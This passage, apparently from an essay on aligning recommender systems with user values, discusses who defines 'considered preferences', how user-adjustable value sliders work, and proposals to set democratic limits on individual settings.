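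Someone also has to decide which preferences count as considered. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, and concede that nobody can measure true preferences. Agarwal and colleagues treat whatever brings people back in the long run as useful. On Twitter, the choice of button determined what "value" meant. A developer who picked a different definition could get a different ranking from the same log, and users would have no way of knowing.

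Sliders give users more control, but someone still has to choose the list of values. Kim and colleagues warn that a fixed list could nudge people towards what its designers prefer. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry that people would shut out values they dislike, and suggest that a platform could use democratic methods to limit how far anyone's settings may depart from those of other users. Alice could then reduce how much tradition she sees but not remove it entirely, because the other users would have decided the minimum.
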